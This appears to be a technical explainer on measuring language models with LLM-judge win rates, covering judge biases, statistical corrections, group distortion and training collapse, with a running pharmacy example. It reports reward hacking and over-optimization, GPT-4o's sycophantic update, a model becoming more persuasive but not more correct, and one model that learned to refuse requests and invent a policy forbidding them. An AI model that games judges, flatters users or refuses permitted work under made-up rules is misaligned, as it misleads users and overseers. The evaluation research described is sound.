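Still, their argument changes how to read a length-controlled win rate. People also preferred longer answers in the PRIMEAPE comparisons, but less strongly than the judges did. Setting the length term to zero removes both the preference that people share and the judge's excess. The pharmacy's customers will receive the successor's answers at their actual length, so the length-controlled rate doesn't estimate how many customers will prefer the successor. The rate is better used as a warning, and if it falls far below the raw rate, the pharmacy should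 ask people to compare some of the pairs that differ most in length.

Hu and colleagues offer an alternative that needs no regression. They prepare baseline answers in several length ranges and compare each new answer with a baseline of similar length. They tested Tülu 2, an open family of models, this way before and after DPO. DPO raised the win rate with and without length matching, but the gain was larger without it, so part of the apparent gain came from longer answers.

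### Order of presentation

The position effect persists in newer judges. Mikhailov and colleagues showed judges each pair of answers in both orders. On average, the judges chose whichever answer came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in 4.2%. Only 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same after the swap. That share varied widely between judges, and was 87% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 31% for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-5 leaned slightly towards the second answer.

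The pharmacy ran every comparison in both orders, so it can check its judge for position bias without running any more. It had 80 ties. If the answer shown first won both times in 60 of them and the answer shown second won both times in only ten, the judge favours the first position, and its verdicts on those 70 prompts are unusable.

The pharmacy should also count every verdict that changed, including changes to or from a tie, because a judge can show little overall position bias and still be unreliable. Qwen3-32B favoured the two positions almost equally, yet it changed nearly a third of its verdicts after a swap.

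### Formatting, jargon and vagueness

To measure the effect of style, an evaluator has to change the style while keeping the content the same. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user or vagueness. The model then rewrote each altered answer into a plain one. Because it had written both answers in a pair, its own habits were less likely to affect the comparison. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature.

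They report two rates for each feature:

skew = pairs where the model prefers the altered answer / all pairs

miscalibration = pairs where the model disagrees with the human majority / all pairs

The tested models preferred the answer with list formatting 89.5% of the time. People often preferred the lists too, so the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. On jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time, which is worse than chance. Across the five features, disagreement averaged 39.4%. The language-model judges, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

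These habits may come from the reward models' training data. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers used a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. A reward model can learn from this to favor lists even where they don't help.

The pharmacy can run a small version of this test by rewriting 100 of the successor's answers in plain prose and asking both the judge and some customers to choose between the two versions. Someone has to check that the rewrites keep all the facts. If the judge chooses the original 85% of the time and customers choose it 80% of the time, formatting isn't much of a problem. If the judge still chooses it 85% of the time but customers choose it only 50% of the time, the successor may be winning because the judge favors bullet points.

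### Preference for its own answers

A judge model may also favour its own answers. Counting how often it ranks them first doesn't test for this bias, because they may really be the best. In the medical test by Ansari and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the whole panel of judges also ranked Opus first.

Ansari and colleagues therefore keep the answer fixed and change only the judge:

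rank bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from the answer's own model

A model's bias towards itself is the number of places higher it ranks its own answer than the other seven judges do on average. All eight models favoured themselves, by an average of 1.22 places, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. They did so without seeing which model had written each answer. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names on 200 of the questions, the bias shrank slightly, by 0.09 places. Hiding names therefore doesn't protect against the bias, and the judges are probably responding to style or habits of reasoning.

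The other judges are an imperfect standard because they have their own biases. Mikhailov and colleagues also compared judges with people, and found self-preference of 5 to 11 points in nine of twelve pairings of a judge with its own or a related model. GPT-4o mini favoured its own answers by 10 points but disfavoured those of an older GPT-4 by 7, and Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavoured its own.

The pharmacy should first find out which model its successor was built on, then avoid judges from that model's family. It can also have two or three unrelated judges label the same stored answers. If a related judge gives the successor a 60% win rate and two unrelated ones give it 52% and 53%, the pharmacy shouldn't rely on the 60%.

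Judges make many of the same mistakes, which limits the value of taking a majority vote among them. Among the five best judges in PRIMEAPE, one judge was wrong on 69% of the comparisons that another got wrong. Their majority vote did slightly worse than the best single judge.

### Preference leakage

A judge can favour another model because that model learned from data produced by the judge or a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Preference Leakage*. Developers often use a strong model both to write training answers for a smaller one and to judge the result. The smaller model, called the student, picks up the strong model's style along with its knowledge, and the judge rewards that style.

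Li, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each write answers to the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate student on each set, then had the teachers judge the students against each other. For each student, they computed how far its win rate under its own teacher exceeded the average from the two teachers being compared:

excess = (win rate from own teacher − average win rate) / average win rate

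The leakage score is the mean of the two students' excesses. Suppose each teacher, acting as judge, gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other student 40%, so the two judges rank the students in opposite order. Each student's average is 50%, so each excess is 10/50 and the score is 20%.

For the GPT-4o and Gemini students built on Mistral 7B, the score was 23.6%. It was lower when the judge was less closely related to the teacher, falling to 8.9% with judges from the same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo in place of GPT-4o, and to 2.8% with more distantly related models from the same companies. It was also lower, at 5.2%, when the teachers only chose between answers for DPO instead of writing the answers for SFT.

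The effect was close to zero between the GPT-4o and Llama students, and the results on relatedness and training method all come from the pair with strong leakage. Judges can't be relied on to detect the effect, since they identified their own students' answers only about as well as chance, while a small classifier told the three students apart 82% of the time. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove stylistic habits cut the GPT-4o–Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%.

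To check for leakage, the pharmacy can list every model that wrote or labelled its training data and choose a judge unrelated to any of them. Its own data looks safe because pharmacists wrote the SFT answers and staff chose the preferred answers. The starting model may be less safe, since its developer may have trained it on another model's output without saying so. The practical test is again a second judge from a different family.

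### A constant answer that won

These checks catch only the biases that someone has thought of. On AlpacaEval 2, a "model" that gave the same irrelevant answer to every question reached an 86.5% length-controlled win rate, so the length adjustment didn't expose it.

A developer who trains against a judge, or keeps whichever variant scores best with it, also selects for that judge's errors, usually without intending to. A high win rate is therefore weaker evidence when it comes from the same judge used to train or select the model. The simplest protection is to read a random sample of the winning answers. Anyone who read even a few of the constant model's answers would have seen the problem.

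### Correcting the win rate with human labels

If people label some of the comparisons, the pharmacy can estimate how much the judge's errors distort the win rate without knowing what causes the errors. The judge's sensitivity is how often it chooses the new model when people prefer the new model. Its specificity is how often it chooses the baseline when people prefer the baseline.

The judge's raw win rate combines correct wins with mistaken ones:

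raw rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges. The formula requires a winner in every comparison, so the examples below treat the pharmacy's 60% as 480 wins in 800 forced choices. The paper also gives a version with more categories, which could treat ties as a third outcome.

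Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and it picks the successor on 480 of 800 prompts, a win rate of 60%. The true rate is then (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3/0.6, or 50%, so the successor is no better than the baseline. People prefer the successor on 400 prompts, and the judge picks it on 360 of them. People prefer the baseline on the other 400, but the judge picks the successor on 120 of those, which brings its total to 480.

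If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8, the true rate is 0.4/0.6, or 67%. Errors that are equally common in both directions pull the raw rate towards 50% and hide part of a real gain. The same raw rate of 60% can therefore mean no improvement or a large one. The judge's overall accuracy can't be used to tell which, because both judges agree with people 80% of the time at the corrected win rates.

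### The corrected interval

The corrected rate has three sources of uncertainty: the choice of prompts, the estimate of specificity and the estimate of sensitivity. Lee and colleagues combine them like this, apart from small adjustments for small samples:

variance = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s + c − 1)²

Here p is the raw rate, t the corrected rate, s the sensitivity, c the specificity and n the number of prompts. Human labellers preferred the new model in m₁ comparisons and the baseline in m₀.

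With a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and 100 labels of each kind, the three terms in the bracket are 0.000300, 0.000525 and 0.000225. Dividing their sum by 0.6² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 5.4 points. The corrected win rate is 50%, with an interval from about 39% to 61%. Even with unlimited prompts, the margin would still be about 9 points in each direction, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

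In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. The example assumes the same sensitivity and specificity, unlimited prompts and a raw rate of 30%. That raw rate corresponds to a true rate of zero, where the interval is unusually short because it can't extend below zero. At the pharmacy's raw rate of 60%, an interval that narrow would require about 640 labels.

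The pharmacy could also ignore the judge and use only human labels. If 200 people each compare one randomly chosen pair and half prefer the successor, the margin of error is about 7 points, compared with nearly 11 for the corrected rate. On Chatbot Arena data, Lee and colleagues also found that none of the seven judges they tested gave a more precise corrected estimate than the human labels alone. When the true rate is 50%, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 85% to improve on the human labels. On AlpacaEval, where the comparisons were easier, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

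Correcting for a judge's errors can make a ranking better or worse. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, correction raised the share of trials that put six models in the right order from 0% to 37%. With GPT-4.1, it lowered the share from 86% to 46% because the noise from the small set of labels outweighed the reduction in bias.

A method called PPI++ avoids most of this noise. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust for luck in which prompts people saw:

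estimate = human rate on labelled prompts + λ × (judge's rate on all prompts − judge's rate on labelled prompts)

Suppose people prefer the successor on 51% of 200 randomly chosen prompts, while the judge prefers it on 62% of those prompts and 60% of all 800. The difference between the judge's two figures suggests that the labelled prompts slightly favoured the successor. To correct for this, the difference is multiplied by a weight λ and added to the human figure. The best λ depends on how well the judge tracks people's preferences, and here it is about 0.6. The estimate is therefore 51 + 0.6 × (60 − 62), or 49.8%, with a margin of about 6 points. If the judge doesn't track people's preferences at all, λ falls towards zero and the estimate relies only on the human labels.

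### Why each model needs its own labels

Labels cost money, so an evaluator with several models may want to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity once and reuse the estimates for all the models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warned that doing so can reverse the result of a comparison.

Suppose the pharmacy tests two variants, both with a true win rate of 50%. The judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both. Its specificity is 0.7 for variant A, which uses lists, which the judge is biased toward, and 0.8 for variant B, which uses plain prose. The raw win rates are 60% and 55%. If the pharmacy corrects both with the figures for A, A gets 50% and B gets (0.55 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6, or 42%, so the correction widens the false gap from 5 points to 8.

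This happens because the correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance, and dividing by a small J magnifies any mismatch between models. Even when J is well above zero, the correction can fail if the judge is meant to detect something rare, as broken rules usually are.

Fiedler found a much worse case with real data, using questions with known answers. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts as the judge placed Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared labels widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval from 19 to 49. J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's. With separate labels for each model, the formula gave an interval more than 100 points wide. PPI++ correctly ranked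 Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 15 points, and its interval did not include the true difference.

Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the models shouldn't share labels. If it includes zero, that is only weak evidence that sharing labels is safe. On mathematics questions the interval included zero, yet shared labels still gave Qwen a seemingly clear lead of 9 points when Gemma was actually ahead by 0.3 points. These experiments tested whether answers were correct, not which answers people preferred, but Fiedler notes that win rates have the same kind of bias.

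The pharmacy has only one comparison to make, so it should use its labels for that. Customers, or people who resemble them, should compare a few hundred randomly chosen pairs of answers from the successor and the current assistant. The pharmacy can then combine their choices with the judge's using PPI++, and publish the raw win rate and the judge's sensitivity and specificity alongside the result. If the confidence interval includes 50%, the pharmacy needs more labels before it can say that customers prefer the successor.

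## What a win rate leaves out

Suppose the pharmacy's judge always picked the answer the customer would pick. The successor's 60% win rate would then describe customers' choices correctly, but the pharmacy would still need to know several other things before replacing its current assistant.

### How much better or worse

Win rate counts a win the same whether the better answer is slightly clearer or keeps a customer out of hospital. Suppose two candidates are each compared with a baseline 800 times, winning 480 comparisons and losing 320. Candidate A's losing answers are all a little less clear than the baseline's. The same is true of candidate B's, except for eight (1% of its answers) that tell customers a dangerous combination of medicines is safe. Both candidates have a win rate of 60%, so the measure doesn't show this difference.

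The pharmacy could ask for the preference margin, meaning how much better one answer is than the other. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, instead use the term for the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. That difference is 20 points for both candidates and gives no information beyond the win rate.

Suppose the judge grades each comparison from −2 to +2, and every difference is slight except for B's eight dangerous answers, which get −2. The average margins are:

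candidate A = (480 − 320) / 800 = 0.20

candidate B = (480 − 312 − 16) / 800 = 0.19

The scale is too short to separate the candidates. If the pharmacy decided that one dangerous answer was as bad as 100 slightly unclear ones, B's average would drop to −0.79, but choosing that weight is a value judgment. Reporting the number of severe losses separately is safer, though eight cases are too few to estimate their rate precisely.

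Another problem is that human graders tend to avoid the ends of a scale, as Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. Their results still suggest that grades are worth collecting, since training on five-point toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by about 22% more than training on a two-point version.

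Strength of preference also matters when customers disagree. Suppose two thirds of customers rate the successor 0.6 and the baseline 0.5 on a satisfaction scale from 0 to 1, while the other third rate the successor 0 and the baseline 1. Average satisfaction is 0.40 with the successor and 0.67 with the baseline. But if all customers always choose the answer they like better, the successor wins 67% of comparisons.

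Less reliable choices would reveal more. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, give each person their own Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( k × (satisfaction with A − satisfaction with B) )

People choose more consistently when k is larger. When k is small, people with a weak preference choose almost at random and their votes nearly cancel, so strong preferences have more influence on the total. In the example, the successor wins 59% of comparisons if k is 20 but 42% if k is 5.

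Gölz and colleagues prove a limit on what any training method can achieve with one comparison per person, however many people take part. In the worst case, the best achievable average satisfaction exceeds what the method delivers by a factor of at least

(k/2) × (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k)

or about 2.5 when k is 5. RLHF and DPO have worse guarantees, because they fit one set of scores to everyone's choices, as if a single "mythical user" had made them all. These are worst cases, and ordinary losses may be much smaller.

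### Whose preferences

A win rate also averages over groups of customers. Suppose 80% of the pharmacy's questions come from customers who prefer the successor 70% of the time. The other 20% come from customers with several prescriptions, who want more caution and prefer it only 20% of the time:

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

If an earlier candidate won 55% of comparisons in both groups, the successor looks five points better overall, even though its win rate in the minority group is 35 points lower.

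*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of annotators who prefer direct answers to carefully caveated ones by 60% to 40%. A model that learns from their pooled choices becomes direct with everyone.

Real groups of people do differ in how they rate answers. Ali and colleagues had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe odds rather than average scores.

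Brodkey and colleagues measured how much satisfaction a group can lose, using people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and used held-back ratings to measure each group's satisfaction. One method they tested, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a mix of options that no other mix beats on average, so it optimises something very close to a win rate. On average, the worst-served group would have been 28% more satisfied with the best fixed mix for that group than with this method's mix. A method that accounted for group membership reduced this shortfall to 8%.

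The pharmacy can report a win rate for each group, but a group that sends 5% of the questions supplies only 40 of the 800. If the successor wins 20% of those, the margin of error is about 12 points. A group's win rate can also hide disagreement among its members. Within each group that Ali and colleagues compared, agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

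Even win rates reported by group can't reveal a preference that neither answer satisfies. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between answers written to reflect different values. They then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. The models' English answers leaned so consistently towards secular and individualist values that they matched only 41% of people's preference scores. A customer who wants something else can still choose between two such answers, and that choice counts towards the win rate just as a satisfied customer's would.

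### What people like and what is good for them

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users had liked the update in tests, but OpenAI withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Offline tests of the new model generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and their usage. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had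 no launch test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving and changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives in every conversation. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

Real users' side-by-side choices produce a win rate from the right judges. OpenAI published no figures from these tests, so we can't tell how large the lead was. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. People can accurately report which answer they like now without knowing how they'll feel about it after a month of similar answers. For example, a pharmacy customer who hopes to drink wine with an antibiotic may prefer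 to hear that it's fine.

The obvious extra measurement is a factual check. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on school mathematics problems. The judge was the same model and didn't see the solutions. In three of five runs, the share of answers the judge accepted rose by 16 to 21 percentage points, while the share that were correct didn't significantly change. The judge accepted 54% of wrong answers before training and 75% to 82% afterwards. Comparing the answers with the solutions would have shown that the model had only become more persuasive.

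Factual checks work only where someone knows the right answer, and many sycophantic replies contain no false statement. For example, a model may get every fact right while encouraging a customer to send an angry letter to their doctor. OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and letting behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also plans to give more weight to testers' impressions.

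### Training against the measure

Reward over-optimization means training a model to score so high on a reward model that its answers get worse, because training also selects for the reward model's errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the classic measurements of this effect.

Human labels were too expensive for this, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. It labelled pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either with reinforcement learning or with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The proxy's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score:

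best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the proxy. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. Choosing from 60,000 lowers the gold score to 1.16, even though the chosen answer has a higher proxy score.

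Gao and colleagues found that a penalty on KL divergence didn't improve the best gold score available at a given distance from the starting model. It only made training stop earlier, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Optimizing a proxy doesn't have to lower the gold score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to true quality plus a constant ranks every answer correctly, so choosing answers by it does no harm. A proxy's errors matter when they favour the answers that training moves the model towards.

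More preference data helps, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit for a simplified model in which the quality of answers follows a normal distribution:

gain ≤ s × √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

M is the number of comparisons, K is the permitted KL divergence, s is the standard deviation of quality between answers, and p is the chance that an answer is relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1 and K isn't the limiting factor, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit by only 37%. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise the limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

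They tested the effect of M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. The square root of log M fitted the best gold scores well, but log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. The evidence is therefore stronger for slow growth than for the exact square-root formula. Both studies also used a model in place of people.

A perfect judge would catch over-optimization, because the win rate would fall along with true quality. A real judge can miss it, so the measurement to add is a win rate from a judge that played no part in training. *ECHO* (2026) found that models that ranked held-out preference pairs more accurately tended to get lower scores from an external judge, with a correlation of −0.78.

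A judge that wasn't used in training can also overrate a model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reports that a separate judge detected falling quality in some runs. In others, the model learned to refuse requests, invent a policy that forbade them and praise its own refusal. Both the training judge and the separate judge gave these responses high scores, and the model also scored well on Arena-Hard.

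### A bias that comes with quality

Even a perfect judge can miss a bias that accompanies good answers. Suppose the pharmacist who writes the clearest answers also likes to recommend one brand of painkiller. A model trained on the pharmacists' answers may learn to mention the brand mostly when it writes clearly. If staff prefer the clear answers, DPO makes both clear writing and mentions of the brand more common. The win rate rises because the answers are better, but it doesn't show that the model now recommends the brand more often.

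In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a model with this kind of habit. When a prompt contained the words "can you", the model tended to write either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't. GPT-4.1 ranked the model's answers, and the highest and lowest for each prompt became a preference pair. Only the preferred answer mentioned "AI" in 41% of the pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.12%. After reinforcement learning or DPO, the share of answers mentioning "AI" rose from 19% to nearly 100%, and the win rate against the starting model rose too.

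When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. Four outside reward models also penalized the word, yet using them to choose the best of several answers made it more frequent, because the model's better answers contained it. A judge not used in training therefore does not prevent this bias here. The same method amplified other planted biases, including brand promotion and sexism.

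Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between bias and quality, and they leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. Even a weak link may be enough to increase bias. Choosing the best of 16 answers raised the bias rate from 11% to 33% when the biased answers were only slightly better, but didn't raise it when they were no better.

The pharmacy can detect a bias like this by counting how often each model mentions a brand, but only if someone suspects that the bias involves brands. Hahm and colleagues also tried a general detector, which checks whether a model's answers to a prompt split into a high-reward and a low-reward cluster. It had a false positive rate of 56%.

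### Variety and other abilities

A judge that sees one answer from each model can't tell whether a model would give everyone nearly the same answer. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) notes that no measure of individual answers will reveal this, because each answer may be good by itself.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers per prompt from versions of Olmo 3. They converted each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and computed:

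diversity = average of (1 − similarity) over all pairs of answers to a prompt

On creative writing, two finished chat models each won more than 97% of comparisons with their base model, but their stories were 63% less diverse. The win rate doesn't measure that loss, and it isn't impressive either, because base models are easy to beat. Preference training wasn't always the main cause of the loss. In the version that reasons before answering, SFT removed 62% of the base model's diversity on average, while DPO, the preference-training step, removed only 4%. In the version that answers directly, DPO removed 23%.

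Developers sometimes sample many answers to a problem and take the most common one, which helps less when a model has lost variety. With 16 samples per problem on school mathematics, this method raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but the reasoning model's by only 0.4, because the reasoning model's answers were nearly identical. The reasoning model was still far more accurate on a single attempt, at 93% compared with 56%.

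Some of the diversity is lost because the model gives fewer wrong answers, so Karouzos and colleagues also measured diversity among correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop in diversity remained, but on one coding test less than 10% did.

Diversity measures can also disagree. On the creative-writing prompts, the reasoning model's answers became much more varied in wording but less varied in meaning. Neither measure shows which viewpoints have disappeared. More variety isn't always better either. The pharmacy, for example, wants the same advice on storing insulin every time. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' answers vary more than the texts they should resemble.

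Training can also damage abilities that the judge doesn't test. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal model against a proxy reward and found that its accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 points, while its answers grew longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. The pharmacy should rerun the current assistant's tests on the successor, including tests of skills that customers seldom need. These tests won't detect damage to abilities they don't cover.

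### Was win rate ever meant to measure this?

Win rates measure only preference, so truth, variety and other abilities need their own tests. Zhang and Ranganath's proof is about which measures respect people's preferences, and it doesn't imply that only preferences matter. A pharmacy that reports a 60% win rate alongside a factual check and a diversity measure is using the win rate properly.

The reply is weaker when a win rate leaves out how strongly people prefer one answer or how much groups disagree, because both are facts about preferences. A pharmacy that announces "our customers prefer the new assistant" would mislead people if one group preferred the old one 80% of the time.

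This way of judging a model fails when its release depends on the win rate alone. OpenAI released a model despite warnings from expert testers because users liked it. To avoid this, the pharmacy should decide before testing which other results would stop the release, however high the win rate.

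## Stability within a training run

A win rate describes a single checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved at a particular training step. This is usually the last checkpoint, but performance may have risen and fallen several times before it, and an earlier one may have been better. Developers therefore save checkpoints and log several signals during training.

### What to log

For RLHF, the log should show the average reward at each step alongside the KL divergence from the starting model, because a high reward is weaker evidence of quality once the model has drifted far.

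Entropy measures how spread out the model's choices of the next token are:

entropy = −Σ p × log p

The sum covers every possible next token, and p is a token's probability. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39. If one token has a probability of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17.

The gradient norm measures how strongly a batch of data pushes the model's weights to change. A surge can mean that noise or a few odd answers dominate the update, while a value near zero means the model has almost stopped learning.

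Average answer length is easy to record. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) trained Llama 3 8B with RLHF. Under a standard algorithm with a weak KL penalty or none, reward rose quickly while answers grew longer. The paper's more conservative algorithm raised reward more steadily and kept lengths stable.

Another signal comes from the software. Most reinforcement learning systems use one program to generate answers quickly and another to compute the updates. Both hold the same model, but they do the arithmetic in a different order and round differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities:

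mismatch = log p_training − log p_generation

The generation software and the training software usually assign nearly the same probabilities to tokens, but *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example where the difference changed the most likely token. After "The problem states", the most likely token was "that" in the generation software and a colon in the training software.

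The last signal to record is the win rate at each checkpoint. It takes more work to collect because a judge has to compare answers, but it's the only one of these signals that directly measures preference.

The pharmacy trains with DPO, which uses stored answers and generates none. The training log will contain the loss, the gradient norm and the probabilities of the stored answers. To measure anything else, the pharmacy has to generate answers from each checkpoint.

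### What a collapse looks like

YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, count a run as collapsed if its reward falls below half its current value within 50 steps and stays there for at least 10. They trained two small models on questions with checkable answers. Four runs collapsed, between about step 160 and step 600, and entropy rose sharply each time.

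Discarding the updates predicted to raise entropy kept all four runs stable for as long as they continued. When updates that would lower entropy were also discarded, all four collapsed earlier than with no filter. These results are much stronger evidence than the correlation alone, because they rule out the explanation that discarding updates stabilized training only by slowing it down.

A collapse can also make a model repetitive. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one model began to give nearly the same answer on all four attempts at a prompt. The algorithm learns by comparing those attempts, so it had almost nothing left to learn from, and the gradient norm fell from about 0.15 to 0.003.

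Whether a run counts as collapsed depends on the definition. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) requires that accuracy stay at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps and that reasoning be unusually short. Under YSS and colleagues' definition, a run whose reward fell from 0.80 to 0.45 and stayed there wouldn't count.

Their definition also doesn't suit RLHF, because the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary. A fall from 2 to 0.5 would count as a collapse, but an equal fall from 12 to 10.5 wouldn't. The pharmacy could instead define collapse by win rate, for instance as three checkpoints in a row at least 10 points below the best so far.

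A drop in reward is often a late sign of instability. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, reports that an AI agent's reward fell about 15 training steps after the number of turns it took per task jumped. It recommends saving a checkpoint and intervening, for example by lowering the learning rate, once the number of turns passes about 1.5 times its usual level.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) tested a fixed warning rule that combines falling entropy with two other signs. The rule detected all three held-out collapses, 73, 53 and 13 steps in advance, and raised at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs. These results are promising, but with only three collapses, the 95% interval for the detection rate is 29% to 100%.

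### When the two programs disagree

Several 2026 studies connect collapse to the mismatch between training and generation software. All the experiments described here used reinforcement learning with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics.

In *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the mismatch rose sharply around step 300, just as accuracy on validation problems collapsed, so it was little use as an early warning. Answer length was a much earlier sign, jumping from about 1,000 tokens to at least 3,000 around step 100. Starting to halve the learning rate at step 125 or 204 prevented the collapse, but starting at step 250 only delayed it.

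The mismatch rose earlier in *LongCat-Next* (2026), along with entropy and the gradient norm, before reward declined. Often only a few tokens caused it. The generation software might give a token a probability above 0.4 and the training software only 0.01, while the probabilities for the rest of the answer differed by about 0.001. A log should therefore include the largest mismatch in each batch as well as the average.

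Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, measure the mismatch by the standard deviation of p_training / p_generation across all tokens in a step, which would be zero if the programs agreed. The standard deviation rose from 0.0142 to 0.0266 in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. It barely changed in a conventional model, from 0.0106 to 0.0108, but that model was also smaller and had different training data. They also report that going back to an earlier checkpoint often fails to prevent a collapse, so doing so may help only if the developer also changes the settings.

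A mismatch that grows during a collapse could be a symptom of it. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* tested whether it is also a cause by training the same mixture-of-experts model with two generation programs: vLLM, which is standard, and VeXact, a new program whose probabilities exactly match those of the training software. With vLLM, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, and the score on a mathematics competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the reward reached 0.753 and the competition score reached 0.534. The mismatch was the only difference between the runs, so it caused the collapse in this setting. A smaller model trained with another algorithm gave the same overall result with three seeds.

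The usual signals didn't always reveal instability. In one run of the smaller model, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over 650 steps while the KL divergence between successive versions of the model stayed nearly flat. The gradient norm spiked only later.

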